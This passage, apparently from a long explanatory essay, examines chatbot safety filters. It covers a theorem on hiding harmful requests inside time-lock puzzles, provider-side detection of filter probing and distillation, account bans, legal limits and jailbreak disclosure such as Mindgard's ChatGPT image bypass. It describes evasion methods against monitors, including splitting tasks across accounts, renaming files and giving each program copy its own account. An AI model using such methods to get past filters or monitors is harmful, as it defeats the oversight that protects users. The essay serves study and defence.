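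$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. Without knowing $p$ and $q$, a solver has to square $r$, take the remainder, and repeat this $t$ times. The steps have to follow one another, so extra computers don't help. The maker can use a shortcut:

$$e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1), \qquad s = r^e \bmod n.$$

With $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, a solver needs ten squarings to reach 16. The maker calculates that 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and gets the same answer from $2^4 = 16$. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a much larger $t$.

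In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution $s$ as the key. An ordinary program for writing innocent messages makes random choices, and the attacker replaces those choices with the puzzle and the encrypted text. Encrypted text looks random, so the resulting message looks like an innocent one. The model has time to solve the puzzle, recover the request and carry it out. A filter that can't run for the $t$ steps needed to solve the puzzle can't tell the message from innocent ones, so it could block the message only by blocking innocent ones too.

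The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that there are many possible innocent messages, and that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot access the model's weights or internal activity. Most importantly, the proof uses a model specially built to look for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions it finds.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model's behavior may be contrived, but they reply that artificial weaknesses have become real ones before. They cite a flaw in Ethereum programs that had seemed theoretical until attackers used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That is a good reason not to dismiss the proof, but an ordinary chatbot does not search its messages for hidden puzzles, and if someone asked it to in plain words, the filter could read the request. The theorem therefore rules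 out a guarantee that works for every model, but it does not show that a filter for a particular chatbot must fail.

A companion theorem covers output filters, including those that run longer than the model. For any model, there is another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's safe ones. This time the researchers construct the standard of harm as well as the model, so that judging an answer requires solving a puzzle hidden in it. They note that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem has little bearing on a plainly written weapon recipe and is more relevant to something like a long business plan that would quietly exclude certain customers, where the harm may become clear only when someone carries out the plan.

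Anthropic's newer designs avoid some of the theorem's assumptions. Its linear probe uses the model's internal activity, which the theorem assumes the filter cannot access. Its self-assessment uses the same model that had the conversation, so the filter is not weaker than the model. But avoiding the theorem's assumptions doesn't prove that these designs work. Ball and colleagues point out that a filter as powerful as the model raises the question of how to make the filter itself trustworthy. A jailbreak that misleads Claude while it answers might also mislead it when it assesses the answer.

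### Models that users run themselves

All these measures depend on the provider running the model. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, the maker never receives the messages, so it can't limit their number or monitor them. The maker may publish a filter to go with the model, as Meta did with Llama Guard, but the user decides whether to run it. Trained refusals are the only safety measure that comes with the weights, and a user can weaken them by training the model further.

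A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can still put filters on its server. These limit misuse of that service, but someone they block can download the same weights and run them without the filters.

Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. The difference may be greater for subjects such as biological weapons, where the strongest closed services concentrate their filters, and smaller for subjects those filters don't cover. If the maker of an open-weight model later discovers a serious weakness, it can release a safer version but can't change or withdraw the copies people already have.

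## Detecting, deterring and working with people who probe chatbots

A provider that runs its model on its own servers receives every message, including those that people send to test its filters, and can often recognise these tests by their pattern. Attackers send much the same messages as researchers who plan to report what they find, so the provider has to decide how to respond.

### What probing looks like from the server

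Someone searching for the edge of a filter sends a message, changes a few words after a block, and tries again. The server receives a long run of near-identical messages, with blocks and answers mixed together. If a filter blocks a share $q$ of an account's messages at random, the chance that the outcome changes from one message to the next is

$$2q(1-q).$$

In Anthropic's trial of its newest classifiers, they flagged 0.05% of exchanges. At that rate, an ordinary user's results would switch between getting through and being flagged about once in 1,000 messages. An investigator who stays near the boundary, where about half of messages get through, would see a switch about every second message.

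Honest users sometimes produce the same pattern. A biologist whose harmless questions are close to what a filter is meant to block may get several blocks in a row and reword each question, as OpenAI's guidance advises.

The simplest detector counts failed attempts, as Baidu's Ernie was already doing in 2023. Suppose a provider bans an account after 20 blocks. An investigator testing prompts near the boundary, where about half are blocked, gets about 40 results from each account, so a study that needs 10,000 results takes 250 accounts. The rule makes the study harder, but it also encourages the investigator to spread the work across more accounts, which makes each one look less suspicious.

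Providers therefore look for links between accounts. The best-documented cases involve distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Distillers want to copy a chatbot's abilities rather than find weaknesses in its safety measures, but they also need many queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could exceed. Anthropic noticed repetitive prompts aimed at a few abilities and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Some companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When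 Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

### Why most alarms can be false

People who probe filters are rare among a chatbot's users, so even an accurate detector mostly flags the wrong people. Let $p$ be the share of users who are probing, $d$ the share of probers that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of other users that it wrongly flags. The number of false alarms for each true one is

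$$\frac{(1-p)f}{pd}.$$

Suppose one user in 10,000 is a prober, and a detector catches 90% of probers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it catches 90 of the 100 probers. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 others, or about 111 false alarms for each prober caught. If a provider banned everyone flagged, more than 99% of the bans would be mistakes.

Catching every prober would hardly help, since there would still be 100 false alarms for each correct flag. Lowering the false alarm rate, $f$, would help much more. With $f$ at 0.1%, there would be 11 false alarms for each correct flag, and $f$ would have to fall to about 0.009% before half of the flags were correct.

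A second check can get closer to that. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, 81 probers and about 100 other users remain flagged. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a biologist who triggers a check for repeated blocks will probably also trigger one for sensitive subjects. A provider can reduce the harm from these mistakes by using the first flag to choose what to examine more closely, as Anthropic does with Claude's self-assessment.

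### Detectors that look at many messages together

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested whether a batch of messages differs from a service's usual traffic. Their detector turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares a new batch $Y$ with an ordinary batch $X$ by computing

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)},$$

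where $k$ measures how similar two messages are and the bars denote averages. The first two terms are the average similarities within each batch, and the last is the similarity between them. If both batches contain the same mix of messages, the terms cancel and the result is close to zero. A batch sent to copy a model usually has a different mix, which raises the result. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing ordinary batches with one another, so it needs no examples of attacks.

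With batches of 1,500 messages, the detector flagged 0.3% of ordinary batches and every batch made up entirely of copying queries. When 5% of the messages in a batch (75) came from an attacker, it flagged 59% of such batches.

The ordinary batches in that experiment came from the same collections of messages used to set the threshold, but real traffic changes from week to week. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested the method on real chat logs. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the actual rate was 11.6%.

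Khilar says much of the difficulty arises because honest users also act together. Students ask about the same homework, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. When a few accounts worked through a standard set of maths questions, as a customer might to evaluate a model, they set off Khilar's detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as a real copying campaign did.

If a group of honest users who behave exactly like the attackers appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share $\alpha$ of weeks, no detector can catch more than $\alpha/\pi$ of the attacks. For example, if such a group appears in one week out of ten and the provider accepts a false alarm in one week out of 100, it can catch at most 10% of the attacks. A better algorithm cannot raise that limit, so the provider needs another kind of evidence that separates the two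 groups.

Khilar's detector worked well in tests where the attacker controlled 14% to 50% of the accounts examined. When the share was 2.5% or less, no detector both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. An attacker with 50 accounts among 100,000 would control only 0.05%. When Khilar's detector raised an alarm, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

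Timing can help find the rest. Outsiders use response times to study hidden filters, and a provider can use request times to study outsiders. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, examined the software that shares an attacker's requests among accounts. If eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending its next request, at most eight requests are in progress at once. The accounts take turns. Let $X_i$ be the number of requests that account $i$ has in progress. Khilar measures turn-taking with

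$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_i X_i\right)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i)},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates. Unrelated accounts give a value near 1. Two accounts that alternate perfectly give 0, because exactly one is always busy and the total never changes.

Khilar combined this with other timing measures and started from a fifth of a campaign's accounts, which another detector would have to identify. After 20 minutes of traffic, the method ranked a randomly chosen campaign account above a randomly chosen other account 92% to 100% of the time for several kinds of software. It never reads the messages. An attacker can evade it by giving each copy of the program its own account, although this can slow the campaign if each account has a tight limit. A company that spreads its own work over several accounts produces the same pattern, so a match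 shows that accounts share software but not that anyone is misusing them.

While these detectors look for copying, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, looked for harmful projects split between accounts. There was a precedent in 2025, when attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the operation by piecing together separate sessions.

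Their monitor first scores each request on its own and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related excerpts together. About 99% of requests never reach this slower step. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 55% at the same rate of false alarms. The improvement is modest, and at that rate either monitor would refuse something in 14,700 of every million harmless conversations.

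The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which Brown and colleagues had not expected. Six testers who could see its internal scores attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user identities. They tended to reuse variants of a jailbreak when they changed identity, and the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related attempts accumulated, so switching accounts does not hide an investigation if the messages stay similar. Testers could delay detection by renaming files or changing vocabulary, which scattered related requests across several groups.

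### Bans, limits and charges

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every six months. The table combines Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) with the January 2026 and July 2026 editions.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

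The figures do not show how many of these people were probing filters. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists other grounds for a ban, including opening an account from an unsupported location. The nearly eightfold rise in 2026 might reflect more abuse, better detection or bulk removal of fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, about 3% of appeals, and 42,000 in the first half of 2026, about 11% of appeals. Those 42,000 reversals were 0.4% of all bans in the period. The true share of mistaken bans is probably higher than 0.4%, because some honest users don't appeal, but probably well below 11%, because people who open accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal when they can open more.

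Providers can also make attempts less rewarding. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) cites early evidence that new methods reduced the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the methods. Distillers especially want the reasoning that Claude writes before an answer, so a classifier blocks attempts to extract it. Accounts that keep trying get tighter limits. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks if that safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Some honest users therefore pay for answers they don't receive. Anthropic also gave up revenue from distillers who had been paying customers.

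These measures would probably do less against someone studying a filter, because every blocked request helps show where the line is between what the filter allows and what it blocks, while a distiller learns nothing useful from a block. Charging for blocked requests would add little to a study that costs less than $100. Tighter limits and bans would matter more, since they reduce the number of results an investigator can collect.

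### When the provider can't tell who is asking

Every detector described here depends on linking requests to one another. A service that deliberately prevents this, as Apple's Private Cloud Compute does, protects people who probe it as well as its other users.

How much privacy users lose when a provider connects requests depends on what data the detector uses. Brown and colleagues' monitor keeps excerpts of suspicious conversations and compares them with other people's, which could expose a patient or a journalist who asked about a sensitive subject for good reasons. Khilar's timing method needs only an account identifier and two recorded times for each request, but it still reveals which accounts belong together. A provider could limit the exposure by deleting these records after a few days, but an attacker could then spread an investigation over a longer period. A provider can't notice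 patterns across users' requests if those requests are completely unlinkable, so it has to decide how much linking to allow.

### What the rules allow

OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 forbid users to reverse engineer its services or try to discover their underlying components, including its models. They also forbid bypassing its safety measures. Anthropic's consumer terms of 2025 similarly forbid reverse engineering. Both make an exception where the law does not permit the restriction. Read literally, such terms prohibit much of what a safety researcher does, and the provider can enforce them without going to court by closing the researcher's account.

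European law limits such terms for software on people's own devices. Under the European Union's Software Directive of 2009, anyone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it. They may also decompile it, or turn the compiled program back into readable code, if this is necessary to make another program work with it. A contract cannot remove either right. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors. None of these rules lists safety research as a reason for decompiling. Because they apply to a copy that the user has, they help someone studying a chatbot's client much more than someone studying a filter on a server.

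In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office recommends exemptions. In October 2024 it recommended against a new one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption would not remove them. An existing exemption for good-faith security research stayed in force.

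That reasoning is persuasive for chatbots on a server. A provider that closes someone's account for sending jailbreaks is enforcing its terms, and a copyright exemption would not restore the account. The reasoning is less persuasive for encrypted files on a device, such as Apple's filter rules, because the researcher has to get past a technical lock. Whether the security exemption covers a study may then depend on whether a badly written safety rule counts as a security flaw.

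### Protection for researchers

Providers have good reasons for restricting this work. They usually cannot tell from the messages whether someone intends to report a jailbreak or use it, and a blanket exception for anyone who claims to be a researcher would be easy to abuse. OpenAI asks people who report vulnerabilities not to publish the details while it works on a fix, because secrecy can protect users. In return, it promises to keep the report confidential and to agree a schedule for disclosure once there is an adequate fix.

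Researchers reply that these restrictions deter careful people more than attackers, who can open new accounts under false names. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed rules. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, and someone independent of the company would help decide who qualifies. The technical safe harbour addresses the more common problem, since automatic enforcement can end a project long before lawyers become involved. It would also leave the provider's staff with fewer false alarms to examine, because known research accounts would no longer trigger them.

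A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, offers narrower protection because it covers only the tests and systems that the company chooses. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got its model to answer ten biology questions, and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is easy to justify for biological weapons, but the same condition on a study of political censorship would let a company suppress embarrassing results. Such terms can also deter people from using a bounty platform. The blogger requilence, who believed that ChatGPT was leaking other users' conversations, reported the problem by email because of concerns about the terms of OpenAI's platform.

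### Mindgard's report on ChatGPT's images

In June 2026 the BBC reported that the security company Mindgard had got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and extremely violent images with a harmless-looking prompt that did not ask for them. According to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised violent images*, which summarises the BBC's report, Mindgard had alerted OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. The researchers easily got around a first attempt at a fix. OpenAI added further safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but the researchers said small variations still worked.

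Mindgard had earlier reported a separate flaw involving sexualised images of real people. Its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) records that the company told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February. OpenAI said it had fixed that flaw, and the researchers told the BBC that they had found another method.

Disclosure therefore led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, though apparently only after a journalist asked. It is less clear how much safer the service became, because Mindgard sells security testing and the news reports do not give its prompts' success rates before and after the changes.

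A success rate matters because a jailbreak may work only some of the time. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the same jailbreak worked on Grok, and the researchers supplied a video. When Axios tried it, Grok refused repeatedly. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts could be true. If a prompt works on a share $q$ of attempts, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

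$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If $q$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 5%, someone who tries five times has a 23% chance of at least one success, and someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance.

### Correcting a filter that learned its rules

The flaw in Eurostar's chatbot was an ordinary software bug: the server verified only the latest message in a conversation. A programmer can fix this by making the server verify every message. Such fixes sometimes fail, but a reviewer can read the new code to check that it follows this rule.

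A learned filter's decisions come from a large number of weights, so engineers can't fix a mistake by correcting a line of code. Instead, they adjust the weights by training the filter on more examples. Training it on the reported prompt and some variations teaches it to block similar messages, but nobody can list every message that would have the same effect. The new training may also make the filter block harmless requests, as happened when Anthropic repaired Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier in June 2026. A provider can instead block the exact prompt with a fixed rule, but that fails as soon as someone rewords it.

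Testing can only estimate how well the correction worked. If engineers try $n$ randomly chosen variations and the filter blocks all of them, they can be about 95% confident that the share still getting through is below

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 successful blocks, as many as 1% of variations might still work. At that rate, an attacker would need about 100 attempts to find one. The estimate covers only the kinds of variation the engineers thought of. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), calls the result a "cat-and-mouse game".

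This makes it difficult to decide when to publish. With an ordinary bug, researchers can wait until most users have the corrected version, when the details are much less useful to an attacker. Variants of a jailbreak may keep working for months, so waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing. Publishing a general description without the prompt is a reasonable compromise, particularly when the same method works on another company's chatbot and that company does not yet know about it.
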